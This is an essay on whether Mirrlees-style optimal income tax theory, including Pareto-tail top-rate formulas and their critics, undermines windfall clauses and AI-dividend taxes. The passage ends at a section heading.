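# Do Mirrlees-style optimal top tax rates limit windfall clauses and AI-dividend taxes?

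## The proposals and the argument against them

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. An AI-dividend tax is a compulsory levy on AI companies, services or capital, with the proceeds going to the public. Both respond to the worry that advanced AI could send an enormous share of the world's income to the shareholders of a few firms while many other people lose their jobs to it. Both would take a large part of the gains at the very top and spread it widely.

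Optimal tax theory, the study of which taxes do the most good once people have adjusted their behaviour to them, seems to offer an argument against taxing AI companies at high rates. In 1971 the British economist James Mirrlees showed that a government that wants the greatest total well-being, but cannot observe how skilled people are, may do best with low tax rates on the last dollars of its highest earners. If high rates do more harm than good when the top earners are surgeons and executives, they may do no better when the top earner is an AI company. The question is whether a result about individual earners carries over to companies in this way.

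### The windfall clause and its schedule

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a firm could promise to let its shareholders keep all profit up to some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that with all of humanity. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing, since hardly any firm would ever reach the ceiling. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did not pursue it for a while, because they did not know whether company directors, who owe duties to their shareholders, could lawfully make such a promise. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that they could, as O'Keefe recounts in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

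The detailed proposal came from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. They measure a company's annual profits, before income tax, against gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold would not do, they argue, because a sum that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy. As a rough mark they put the start of windfall profits at 1 percent of world product. What a company owes then depends on which bands its profits reach:

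| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The 1 percent band mostly prepares companies for larger payments. A company in it would give about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The band also serves a legal purpose, because a company that has paid small sums for years will find it hard to argue later that it never took the promise to be binding. Substantial giving begins in the next band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history with profits that high. Apple's profits in 2018 came to about 0.06 percent of world product. They estimate that a firm in the 50 percent band with a profit margin of 20 percent would be collecting at least half of all the revenue in the world.

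O'Keefe and colleagues call this schedule a sketch and think the ideal one might differ a great deal from it. They also list conditions that any version should meet. One is that a signatory should always be better off with higher profits, so that no firm has a reason to hold its profits down. The schedule meets this condition, since even in the top band a firm keeps half of each extra dollar before tax. But the condition doesn't guarantee that a firm will invest in research to raise its profits, because the firm may not think fifty cents of each extra dollar enough to pay for that research. O'Keefe and colleagues seem aware that more work is necessary here, because they ask for input from experts in several fields, including optimal tax theory.

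Unlike a windfall clause, an AI-dividend tax is compulsory, and usually one country collects it and spends the money on its own residents. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many options, including taxes on AI revenue, on windfall profits and on tokens (the small chunks of text that AI models process). A clause and a tax can coexist. In a shorter conference version, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) grant that taxation might be the better policy overall. They argue for the clause on the grounds that it requires the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and that its money can cross borders.

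### Some vocabulary

Arguments about taxes at the top go wrong when people confuse the marginal rate, which is the share a tax takes of the last dollar of income or profit, with the average rate, which is the share it takes of the total. Under the windfall schedule, a company with profits of 2 percent of world product would face a marginal rate of 20 percent but an average rate of only about 10 percent, because its first profits are almost untaxed. A firm deciding whether to expand will look at the marginal rate, which determines how much of the extra profit it keeps. If it is deciding whether to enter the business, it will also consider the average rate.

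Utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's well-being, with each person weighted equally. A policy that takes five units of well-being from one person and gives three units each to two others therefore raises utilitarian welfare. Diminishing marginal utility is the idea that an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as is commonly assumed, an extra dollar adds a hundred times as much to the well-being of someone on $10,000 a year as to that of someone on $1 million.

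Together, these two ideas imply that if nobody changed their behaviour, the best policy would be to level incomes completely. But people do change their behaviour, and economists measure how much with an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in reported income when the share people keep of an extra dollar rises by one percent. For example, if the government cuts the marginal rate from 50 to 45 percent, people keep 55 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50. That is a 10 percent rise, so with an elasticity of 0.25, their reported income goes up by about 2.5 percent.

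The size of a lump-sum payment does not depend on anything the recipient does. A bill that US senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would give the public half of the largest American AI companies. In *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, McNeal (2026) reports an estimate that everyone in the country would get about $1,000 a year from it. Nurses would get the same payment whether or not they took an extra shift, so it does not change the reward for the shift, though it may make them feel a little less need to work.

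Lump sums also allow a tax system to redistribute a good deal without high marginal rates at the top. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public finance in the age of AI* that even a flat tax becomes progressive if its proceeds are shared equally among everyone. With a flat rate of 30 percent and a grant of $10,000, someone who earns $50,000 pays a net 10 percent of their income and someone who earns $1 million pays 29 percent, though both face a marginal rate of 30 percent. So a low optimal top marginal rate doesn't imply that the rich should contribute little.

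### The inference

Here is the case against high windfall rates, one step at a time:

1. A utilitarian should favour whichever policy produces the greatest total welfare.
2. The income tax that solves the Mirrlees model produces the greatest total welfare within reach of a government that sees what people earn but not how skilled they are.
3. That tax has a low marginal rate on the highest incomes.
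4. Extreme gains from AI are income of the kind that the model covers.
5. A windfall clause or an AI-dividend tax acts like a marginal rate on the highest incomes.
6. So a windfall clause or an AI-dividend tax with high rates lowers total welfare, and a utilitarian should oppose it.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published it with Mirrlees's result as the reason. It is hardly a straw man, though, because advocates of the clause have supplied a fair amount of the material for it.

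O'Keefe and colleagues already reason in utilitarian terms in their windfall clause proposal. They argue that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so transfers from rich to poor may raise total welfare. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe also speaks well of John Harsanyi, who held that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. Both the proposal and the interview mention incentives only briefly. O'Keefe and colleagues grant in a footnote to the proposal that weaker incentives to earn "may generate offsetting drawbacks", and O'Keefe says in the interview that progressive distribution seems better "all else equal and ignoring incentive effects". The Mirrlees model starts from the same utilitarian premise but includes incentive effects.

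O'Keefe and colleagues themselves compare the clause with an income tax, describing its schedule in the conference version as working much like one. In the 2020 proposal, part of their answer to the worry that the clause would discourage innovation is an endnote on personal taxes. Citing a popular book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, they write that there is some evidence that governments could raise the top rates of personal income tax without serious damage to growth. Because they use this evidence to defend the clause, they can't easily object when a critic applies the theory of personal income tax to it.

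The closest thing to this argument in print is a 2020 comment by a user named Larks on O'Keefe's *FHI Report* (2020), the post that introduced the proposal to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. O'Keefe and colleagues had considered the view that the ideal corporate tax rate is zero, but mainly as a point about who bears the tax, since corporate income goes to shareholders, many of whom are not rich. Larks replied that this missed the main argument, which comes from a pair of results by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd. Roughly, a tax on the return to capital discourages investment, which slows growth, and over a long enough period the lost growth makes everyone poorer, including the people who receive the revenue.

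Larks illustrated this with a moderately risky project that returns 20 percent before tax. If corporate tax takes about 25 percent of the profit and the clause takes another 50 percent, investors are left with a return of 5 percent, which is almost certainly too little to attract them. This example uses the highest rate in the clause's schedule. In the 20 percent band, the same project would return 11 percent, and it is much less clear that investors would reject it. O'Keefe conceded in reply that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent and that Larks's sources made good points the proposal had not adequately addressed, but argued that the benefits probably outweigh this drawback.

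Chamley and Judd make a different argument from Mirrlees, however. Their results concern saving and investment over time, whereas Mirrlees asked how taxes on earnings affect work. The practical advice differs as well. Larks would leave investment untaxed and redistribute through taxes on individuals' income or consumption, but Mirrlees thought the top rate of tax on individuals' income should be low. Anyone who accepted both positions without qualification would have little room to tax AI fortunes at any point between the company and its owners.

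Korinek and Lockwood, who specialise in this kind of economics, give some reason to doubt premises 4 and 5, which carry Mirrlees's result over to AI. In their summary of the theory for today's economy, the main drawback of progressive taxes is that people work less. A company's profits may depend on how hard somebody works, but also on capital, patents, luck or a lack of competitors. Korinek and Lockwood also class the windfall clause with sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership, which they think can spread the gains from AI without the distortions that come from taxing ordinary returns on capital. If that is right, the clause does not act much like a top tax rate. But they discuss the clause only briefly, and a promise to hand over half of each extra dollar may still affect investment even if the company made it freely. The clause also differs from a top tax rate in who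 spends the money. In the Mirrlees model, a government spends the revenue to raise welfare. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, fears that in practice a chief executive would direct perhaps half of the company's profits under the name of philanthropy.

The argument also has a gap even if all five premises are true. The premises show, at most, that a high rate is worse than the best rate. To show that a high windfall rate lowers welfare, the argument must compare it with what would happen otherwise. Suppose the best marginal rate on some AI gain is 30 percent and existing taxes take 20 percent. A clause that takes another 20 percent brings the total to 40, which is ten points above the best rate, while the present system is ten points below it. Which is worse depends on how fast welfare falls on either side of the best rate, and the premises don't establish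 that. If the best rate were 15 percent, the same clause would make things worse. So Mirrlees's finding of low rates at the top isn't enough. The argument must also specify how low those rates are and which assumptions about skills and work produced them.

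## How Mirrlees arrived at low top rates

In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971), Mirrlees first derived some rather weak general conditions that the best income tax must satisfy. The marginal rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but whether it should rise or fall with income depends on how skills vary and how people feel about work. The low rates come from numerical examples at the end of the paper, so anyone who uses them to argue against windfall clauses also relies on the assumptions behind those examples.

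### The model

People in the model differ only in their skill, n, which is what they would produce if they worked every available hour. Someone who works a fraction y of the available time earns z = ny, pays tax or receives a payment from the government, and consumes the resulting income, x. In the examples, well-being is log x + log(1 − y), where 1 − y is leisure, so a 1 percent increase in consumption is worth as much to a person as a 1 percent increase in leisure.

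The government chooses a tax schedule, which determines how much a person can consume at each level of earnings. It tries to maximize total well-being, but it must balance its budget.

If the government could tax skill directly, it would charge each person a fixed sum regardless of how much they worked. Mirrlees calculated the outcome as a benchmark. Under the utilitarian objective, everyone would consume the same amount, but the most skilled would work the longest hours because their time produces the most, so they would be worse off than less skilled people.

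An income tax cannot achieve this, because skilled people are free to earn less. Suppose a clerk produces $25 an hour and a surgeon $100. The government would like the clerk to work 1,600 hours, earn $40,000 and consume $45,000. It would like the surgeon to work 2,000 hours, earn $200,000 and consume $60,000. But the surgeon can earn $40,000 in 400 hours and consume $45,000. Most surgeons would probably give up $15,000 of consumption for 1,600 more hours of leisure, and the government would pay each of them $5,000 instead of collecting $140,000.

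So the government has to choose a schedule under which nobody gains by earning what a less skilled person earns. For any two skill levels n and m, this requires

u(x(n), z(n)/n) ≥ u(x(m), z(m)/n),

where u is well-being, x(m) and z(m) are the consumption and earnings of a person with skill m, and z(m)/n is the time that a person with skill n would need to earn that much. It follows that well-being must rise with skill at a certain speed. With the well-being function above, a person who is 1 percent more skilled than a colleague must be better off by 0.01 × y/(1 − y), where y is the share of the time that the colleague works. If the colleague works half the time, that is the same gain as 1 percent more consumption.

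The required gain is smaller if the colleague works less, so the best tax discourages some useful work. When the government makes earning at one level less worthwhile, it can tax everyone above that level more without causing them to reduce their earnings to that level.

### The calculated rates

To calculate numerical results, Mirrlees assumed that skills are lognormally distributed, meaning that the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.39. He took this figure from data on employment incomes in various countries and meant it to be realistic.

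Mirrlees then varied the government's objective with a parameter, β. The government is utilitarian when β is 0 and gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off when β is 1. In his examples with β at 1, a small gain in well-being for someone at the 10th percentile of skill counts nearly three times as much as the same gain for someone at the 99th.

He also varied X/Z, total consumption divided by total earnings. When X/Z is below 1, the income tax has to raise money for public spending, and when it is above 1, the government can use money from elsewhere to pay out more than the tax brings in.

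These are the marginal rates, in percent, in the first five examples:

| Case | Objective | X/Z | z = 0.05 | z = 0.10 | z = 0.20 | z = 0.30 | z = 0.40 | z = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utilitarian (β = 0) | 0.93 | 26 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | Utilitarian (β = 0) | 1.10 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | More egalitarian (β = 1) | 1.20 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 |
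| 4 | More egalitarian (β = 1) | 0.98 | 34 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| 5 | More egalitarian (β = 1) | 0.88 | 39 | 36 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 21 |

Median earnings are between 0.14 and 0.17 in these examples, and a person at the 99th percentile earns between 0.42 and 0.45. The highest earnings in the table are therefore only about three times the median, which might be true of a successful engineer's earnings but hardly of an AI company owner's.

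Mirrlees found that with lognormal skills and this well-being function, the best marginal rate approaches zero as skill increases without limit. But it does so slowly, and he warned that zero is a poor approximation even for people very near the top. The limit depends on the lognormal shape, since a distribution with more people at extreme levels of skill can have a limit well above zero.

Raising the marginal tax rate on a narrow band of earnings collects a little more tax from everyone above the band without changing their marginal rate, but it gives people inside the band less reason to work. A high rate therefore works best where there are many people above the band for each person in it. With a spread of skills of 0.39, a band of skill 1 percent wide has about 49 people above it for each person inside at the median, about 22 at the 90th percentile, and about 15 at the 99th. A high rate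 on top earners would discourage them from working and raise little from people who earn even more.

A high rate at the very bottom redistributes little, even though almost everyone earns more than that band and so pays the tax, because the money goes back to nearly everyone. In the four cases for which Mirrlees gives the rate on the first dollar of earnings, the rate rises a little at first (in case 1, from 23 percent to 26 percent at earnings of 0.05) and then keeps falling as earnings rise.

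Falling rates may not be a general feature of such models. Tuomala (2003), in *On Optimal Non-linear Income Taxation*, kept the formal structure of the 1971 model and found that the conclusion depends on the function used to represent the well-being people get from consumption.

### The flat-tax reading

These numbers surprised Mirrlees, who had expected a rigorous utilitarian analysis to provide "an argument for high tax rates". He was also struck by how close the schedules were to straight lines, which represent a flat rate combined with an equal payment to everyone. He guessed that a government would lose little welfare by adopting a straight-line schedule, though he did not calculate the loss.

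The economist David Henderson goes further in a short biography of Mirrlees on the economics website Econlib. According to Henderson, Mirrlees found that the top marginal rate should be only about 20 percent and that everyone else should face about the same rate, which justified what people now call a flat tax.

The 20 percent figure fairly describes the right-hand side of the table, where rates run from 15 to 21 percent, but it describes the rest less well. In case 5 the rate falls from 39 percent for low earners to 21 percent for high earners, so the schedule is not very flat. In a sixth example, where skills vary much more, rates are roughly 50 to 60 percent.

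Henderson also leaves out the payments to low earners. In case 1, someone who earns 0.05 receives a net payment worth 34 percent of those earnings, and in case 3 the payment is worth 113 percent. Mirrlees took his results as strong support for a negative income tax, under which the government tops up low earnings and gradually withdraws the help as people earn more.

Mirrlees later stopped believing in low, flat rates. Blundell and Preston (2019), in *Principles of tax design, public policy and beyond*, quote him as saying in 1996 that marginal rates should be higher than in his first calculations, and that in many later models they were highest in the middle of the income range.

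### The zero rate on the highest earner

Henderson also credits Mirrlees with proving that the marginal rate on the highest-income person should be zero, but Blundell and Preston point out that other people proved this. Mirrlees assumed that skill has no upper limit, so his model has no highest earner.

In *On Income Distribution, Incentive Effects and Optimal Income Taxation*, Sadka (1976) added an upper limit on skill and proved that the best marginal tax rate on the most skilled person is then zero. In *On the shape of optimal tax schedules*, Seade (1977) reached the same conclusion in a more general setting.

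The proof uses a small change to the tax schedule. Suppose the highest earner makes $10 million and faces a marginal rate of 40 percent. The government then cuts the rate on earnings above $10 million to zero and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged.

Nobody is worse off, because everyone can still earn what they earned before and pay the same tax. The highest earner had stopped working at the point where keeping 60 cents of another dollar was no longer worth the effort. The highest earner now keeps the whole dollar, and so works more and is better off while paying the same tax. A few people who earned slightly less might also decide to earn more than $10 million. They would then pay the same tax as the highest earner, which is at least as much as they paid before.

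So revenue does not fall, nobody loses and somebody gains, which means the original schedule was not the best one. The same reasoning rules out any other positive rate at the top, and Sadka had already ruled out negative ones. The result depends little on how the government weighs the interests of rich and poor. A government that wanted money for the poor could tax the extra earnings at 20 percent instead of zero. It would collect more than it did at 40 percent, because at that rate there were no extra earnings to tax.

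The proof doesn't work below the highest income. If the government stopped taxing additional earnings above $5 million, everyone who already earned more than that would pay less, and the government would lose revenue. Nobody earns more than the top earner, so the government would lose no revenue by not taxing additional earnings above that person's income.

The theorem also does not determine the average rate. In the example, the highest earner may already be paying $4 million in tax and will keep paying it.

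Saez (2001), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, concluded that the theorem applies only to the very highest taxpayer and has no practical interest. Saez cited simulations by the economist Matti Tuomala in which the best rate drops to zero only very close to the highest income. Saez also used American tax returns for 1992 and 1993 to check how far various incomes were from the top. If a threshold is near the highest income, the average income of people above it should be close to the threshold itself. The average was about double the threshold, both at $150,000 and at $30 million.

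In a 2006 remark that Blundell and Preston quote, Mirrlees himself called the zero top rate "practically irrelevant" and added that it was not even a good approximation for incomes within 10 percent of the highest possible.

Even if a windfall clause only ever binds one company, the theorem about one taxpayer can be used only if whoever writes the schedule knows in advance the highest profit that any company could make. The top band of the windfall schedule has no upper end, and nobody knows where within it a company would end up, if it got there at all. If someone did know, the theorem would support taking a large fixed sum and leaving the last dollar untaxed, which is hardly an argument for taking less.

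Blumkin, Sadka and Shem-Tov (2014) derived a more serious version of the result in *International tax competition*, where skilled workers can move between countries that compete for them through tax rates. They found that each country's best marginal rate approaches zero as income rises, even if skill has no upper limit. In their simulations, the effect covers a substantial range of high incomes. This could matter to a single country that wants to tax the earnings of AI researchers who are willing to leave. It matters less if countries agree on a common rate, because the low rates come from competition between them.

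### Revenue from outside the income tax

The income tax in the 1971 examples does not have to raise much money. Mirrlees chose fairly large values of X/Z, which he explained correspond to economies where the profits of public production, or taxes on private profits and purchases, pay for most public spending. Allègre (2025), in *What has the optimal taxation paradigm taught us?*, attributes the low optimal rates to this small revenue requirement.

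This weakens the inference from Mirrlees to AI companies. He took taxes on profits as given and did not ask how high they should be. He calculated low rates on earnings by assuming that profit taxes and other sources fund most government spending, so it would be odd to use those rates as an argument against taxing profits. The examples don't support high profit taxes either, because they don't model how the outside money is raised, and a real tax on profits might discourage investment.

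Cases 1 and 2 show the effect of additional outside money, since both have a utilitarian objective and the same skills. In case 1, Mirrlees set X/Z at 0.93, so people consume 7 percent less than they earn and the difference goes to public spending. In case 2 the ratio is 1.10, so they consume 10 percent more than they earn.

The extra money is worth about 17 percent of total earnings. It lowers the optimal marginal rate from 26 to 21 percent for people who earn 0.05, but only from 16 to 15 percent for those who earn 0.50. A person with no earnings can consume 0.05 instead of 0.03. People also work a little less, with someone at the median working 42 percent of the available time instead of 45 percent.

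An AI-dividend tax that raised this much money for a government without doing harm elsewhere would therefore be a reason to tax low earners less and guarantee everyone a higher income. It would hardly change the optimal tax rate on high earnings. A windfall clause whose money went abroad would not be a reason to lower those taxes or raise the guaranteed income at home.

Heathcote and Tsujiyama (2021), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, find a similar pattern in a model fitted to the American economy. When the government needs little revenue, the best marginal rates rise with income all the way up. As it needs more, the schedule becomes flatter and then U-shaped, with high rates at both ends. High rates at the top always do a lot to reduce inequality, so the government wants them however much revenue it needs, but the case for high rates at the bottom depends on whether it can already afford generous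 payments to everyone.

Allègre thinks that higher spending needs would raise the rates in the 1971 model without changing the basic shape of the schedule. Cases 3 to 5 suggest that the shape does change somewhat. As X/Z falls from 1.20 to 0.88, the gap between the rates on low and high earners doubles from 9 points to 18. But the rates never rise with income, even in the cases with the most outside money, so outside money alone does not lead to high top rates.

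### Mirrlees's reservations

Mirrlees suggested that readers might regard his theory as covering taxes on earned income, not income from property. Nobody in the model saves or invests, because it covers only a single moment. An AI company's profits are mostly property income for its shareholders, so premise 4, which treats extreme gains from AI as the kind of income the model covers, goes beyond what Mirrlees claimed.

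He also said he would hesitate to apply his conclusions to highly skilled people, because many of them enjoy their work up to a point and might do nearly as much of it at a higher tax rate. He therefore recommended a roughly straight-line tax schedule only if highly skilled labour does not respond much less to taxes than he had assumed. He may also have assumed too strong a response from workers in general. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* (Stern, 1976) drew on estimates in which people substitute between leisure and goods about half as readily as he had assumed.

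In cases 1 to 5, virtually everyone works and the guaranteed income is low. Mirrlees also said he would not want to see this conclusion applied in real economies, because anyone in the model who wants a job can have one. Where jobs are scarce, he thought the guaranteed income should perhaps be high enough that the number of people who choose not to work matches the shortage of jobs.

Premise 2 is that the Mirrlees tax produces the greatest welfare achievable by a government that can see earnings but not skill. This is a little too strong even on Mirrlees's own terms. Allègre notes that Mirrlees formally assumed in his 1971 paper that the state has perfect information about individuals, and then restricted it to a tax on income. Later economists recast the problem as one of hidden skill. Either way, the calculation finds the best tax on earnings with everything else held fixed, and a government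 that can also use other taxes might do better.

Mirrlees concluded that the income tax is much less effective at reducing inequality than people had often supposed, so it would be good to devise other taxes to complement it. One of his suggestions was a tax based on hours worked as well as earnings. A government that knew both could work out each person's skill and reach the benchmark that an income tax cannot. He also considered using IQ tests to estimate skill, reasoning that people care too much about their scores to fail on purpose. He admitted that evasion would be a serious risk, but he thought it very desirable to find a way to offset the "unmerited favours" that people receive from their genes and families.

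Advocates of a levy on AI profits could present it as a complementary tax of this kind. They would have to show that the levy doesn't lead people to produce less, which is the problem Mirrlees found with the income tax.

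## How the spread of skills changes the top rate

In five of his six numerical examples, Mirrlees used a spread of skills that he considered realistic. In the sixth, he raised the standard deviation of log skill from 0.39 to 1, and the tax rates were no longer low.

### The sixth example

A person at the 99th percentile of skill produces about two and a half times as much in an hour as the median person when the spread is 0.39, and about ten times as much when it is 1. Mirrlees left median skill unchanged and used the more egalitarian of his two objectives. People consume 93 percent of what they earn in this example, which places it between cases 4 and 5. The wider spread therefore probably explains most of the difference in results.

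The marginal rates in case 6 are roughly 50 to 60 percent, far above those in cases 4 and 5, and the guaranteed income is also much higher. Someone who does no work consumes a little over half the population average, compared with less than a third in cases 4 and 5. As a result, 27 percent of people don't work, whereas almost everyone works in the other five examples. Those who don't work could produce at most about half as much as the median person.

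Mirrlees's tentative explanation was that redistribution brings a larger benefit where skills differ more. An income tax discourages work in any economy, and where skills differ little, this harm is large compared with the benefit.

A wider spread also puts more people above each band of skill for each person inside it. With a spread of 1, a band 1 percent wide has about 125 people above it for each person inside if the band is at the median, and about 38 if it is at the 99th percentile. Both ratios are roughly two and a half times as high as with a spread of 0.39. A high rate on the band therefore collects more money for each person it discourages.

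In 1971, Mirrlees did not think such a wide spread was realistic. He called it "just conceivable" if employers came to know much more about the abilities of individual workers. But the example shows that a utilitarian who accounts for incentives can favor high tax rates if people's skills are unequal enough.

### Thin and thick tails

Case 6 still assumes lognormal skills, so even there the optimal rate eventually falls towards zero. Far up the tail, the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of skill, so it halves only when skill is squared.

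The main alternative is the Pareto distribution, which Vilfredo Pareto used in the 1890s to describe high incomes. In a Pareto tail, the number of people above a given income falls by the same proportion every time that income doubles. If the Pareto parameter, a, is 2, a quarter of the people who earn more than $1 million earn more than $2 million, and a quarter of those earn more than $4 million. In a lognormal tail, the number falls by a larger proportion with each doubling, so extremely high incomes are much rarer.

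Mirrlees also calculated that if skills have a Pareto tail, the best marginal rate at the top approaches 2/(1 + a) with the well-being function from his examples. That is 50 percent if a is 3 and 67 percent if a is 2, and he thought incomes from employment had a tail roughly in this range. In a variant where people care twice as much about consumption relative to leisure, the rate is 60 percent when a is 3, a case he described as perhaps not completely unrealistic.

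The 1971 paper contains top rates about three times as high as the ones it became known for. Mirrlees chose the lognormal distribution for his calculations even though he knew that employment incomes had a roughly Pareto tail. He reasoned that productivity might be distributed differently from income, and that the lognormal was the most plausible simple candidate. He may have been right, but nobody can observe productivity directly, so the low top rates depend on a guess about how it is distributed.

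### The top-rate formula

Later economists found a way to calculate the top rate without guessing at the distribution of skills. In 1998 Peter Diamond studied Pareto tails in a version of the model where extra money does not make people work less. In 2001 Saez expressed the top rate in terms of things economists can try to measure. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, explain the result using a small tax rise.

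Suppose a government taxes all income above a threshold, z\*, at a rate t. The N people above the threshold have an average income of zm. The government raises the rate by a small amount, dt.

If nobody changed their behaviour, the government would collect an additional

N × (zm − z\*) × dt,

because the higher rate applies only to the part of each income that is above the threshold.

The top earners lose this money. If a dollar in their hands is worth g dollars of public revenue, their loss counts as

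g × N × (zm − z\*) × dt.

They also report less income, because they keep less of each extra dollar. The share they keep, 1 − t, falls by a proportion dt/(1 − t). With an elasticity of e, their average income falls by e × zm × dt/(1 − t), and the government loses a fraction t of that from each of them:

N × e × zm × t/(1 − t) × dt.

At the best rate, the money raised is worth exactly as much as the two losses together, so

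(1 − g) × (zm − z\*) = e × zm × t/(1 − t).

In a Pareto tail, zm/(zm − z\*) is the same at every threshold and equals a. Substituting a and rearranging gives

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e).

The parameter a matters because the tax rise collects money only on income above the threshold, while people's response is proportional to their whole income. If most top earners are just above the threshold, a is large, and the tax rise discourages a lot of work and raises little revenue.

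In 2007 an American needed about $400,000 to be in the top 1 percent of earners, and the average income in that group was about $1.2 million. This makes a equal to 1.2/(1.2 − 0.4), or 1.5. Diamond and Saez combine it with an elasticity of 0.25, which they consider a mid-range estimate, and set g to zero, so the government considers only the revenue it raises from top earners. The best top rate is then 73 percent.

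If the top rate rose by one percentage point and nobody changed their behaviour, the average member of the group would pay $8,000 more. The actual top rate at the time was about 42.5 percent, including state and sales taxes. If the rise started from there, changes in behaviour would cost the government about $2,200 per person, so the rise would be well worth making. If it started from 73 percent, they would cost about $8,000, and the government would gain nothing.

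The table shows how the best rate depends on concentration at the top, with g still at zero and e at 0.25:

| Pareto parameter (a) | Average income above a threshold | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times the threshold | 57% |
| 2 | 2 times the threshold | 67% |
| 1.5 | 3 times the threshold | 73% |
| 1.1 | 11 times the threshold | 78% |

The top rate rises with concentration, but not by much. Average income is finite only if a is above 1, so at this elasticity the rate stays below 80 percent however concentrated top incomes become.

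If incomes instead followed a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.39, people in the top 1 percent would earn on average only about 15 percent more than the group's minimum income. Then a would be about 7.6 and the best rate 34 percent, and the rate would keep falling at higher thresholds. Mirrlees's own figures were lower still, because people in his model respond more strongly to taxes and the government gives some weight to what top earners lose.

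Premise 3 of the argument against windfall clauses, that the best income tax has a low marginal rate on the highest incomes, is false with a Pareto tail and a moderate elasticity. Critics therefore can't appeal to a general finding that top rates should be low. A 50 percent windfall rate could still be too high, since companies and their shareholders pay other taxes on the same profits.

### The dispute over the shape

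Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan (2009), in *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice*, question whether the tail of skills is thick and conclude that the best marginal rates could well decline at high incomes. They point out that Saez had to make many debatable assumptions to infer people's abilities from their incomes. They looked instead at hourly wages in an American household survey, among people who earned between about $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A lognormal curve and a Pareto curve fitted these wages almost equally well.

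The choice of skill distribution makes a large difference to the results. In their simulations, lognormal skills lead to marginal rates that decline slightly as income rises. When they add a Pareto tail above about $43 an hour, with a equal to 2, marginal rates rise with income above about $50,000. Under a third distribution that lies mostly between these two, the best rate is between 48 and 50 percent for almost everyone, and the least able receive a payment worth just over 60 percent of average income.

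This flat tax has a high rate, unlike the low flat tax that people associate with Mirrlees. Heathcote and Tsujiyama attribute the high rates in these simulations partly to the assumption that 5 percent of people cannot produce anything, so the government needs a lot of revenue to support them.

Diamond and Saez reply that the survey has little information about top earners. In 2005 the top 1 percent started at an income of about $350,000, far above the range that Mankiw and colleagues examined. Diamond and Saez used tax returns instead and calculated the parameter *a* at thresholds of up to $1 million. It was close to 1.5 at every threshold above $300,000, whereas in a lognormal tail it would have kept rising. They also argue that economists don't need to know the distribution of ability, because the top-rate formula uses only reported incomes and how they respond to taxes.

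Diamond and Saez seem to be right about the shape of the income distribution. But Mankiw and colleagues also cite evidence that people with higher incomes respond more strongly to taxes. If this response, e, rises with income, the best rate might fall towards the top even though a is constant.

Simulations by Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, give some support to the lognormal. He compared how much optimal taxes reduce inequality in a model with how much actual taxes reduce it in various countries. The two were closer when ability was lognormal than when it had a Pareto tail. But this is evidence about ability only if governments already tax optimally. If they tax the rich too little, the wrong distribution could match actual taxes better than the right one.

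Heathcote and Tsujiyama based their distribution on a survey that takes special care to include wealthy households, and estimated a Pareto parameter of about 2.2 for labour income. The optimal marginal rate in their model rises from 5.5 percent for the least productive households to 67 percent for those who make around $350 an hour. When they replace the thick tail with a lognormal one, optimal rates decline over most of the distribution, so this result also depends on the thick tail.

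The rates at the bottom depend on other assumptions. In their main model, families can insure each other against some differences in pay, which leaves less for the government to insure. Without this family insurance, the schedule becomes flatter but still rises. If the extra risk takes the form of many more people with very low productivity, the schedule becomes U-shaped, as it does when the government needs a lot of revenue.

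*Efficient redistribution* (Boar and Midrigan, 2022) reaches a result that looks closer to Mirrlees's. In its model of the American economy, people save as well as work, and the income tax covers both wages and returns on wealth. Ability is roughly lognormal for most people, but about one household in 5,000 is in a "super-star" state with 504 times the average ability, and these households earn 12 percent of all income. Even so, a flat income tax combined with an equal payment to everyone achieves 87 percent of the welfare gain that a utilitarian government could get from income and wealth taxes with rising rates.

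The flat rate of 56 percent would be a large tax increase for the top 1 percent of American households, which Boar and Midrigan estimate faced a marginal rate of about 39 percent. The increase would be even larger for the median household, which faced about 27 percent, but that household would also receive the payment.

Tax rates that rise with income add little in this model because the flat rate is already so high. If the government taxes the rich more, they work and save less, so it has little extra revenue to hand out. Lower saving also leaves firms with less capital, which reduces wages. The shape of the tail matters less in this model. In all the variations Boar and Midrigan tried, including one without super-stars, a flat tax achieved at least 72 percent of the possible gain.

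A critic of windfall clauses could therefore cite respectable work that supports flat or even slightly falling marginal rates. The critic would find it much harder to support *low* top rates with models that account for the observed concentration of incomes.

### What AI does to the spread

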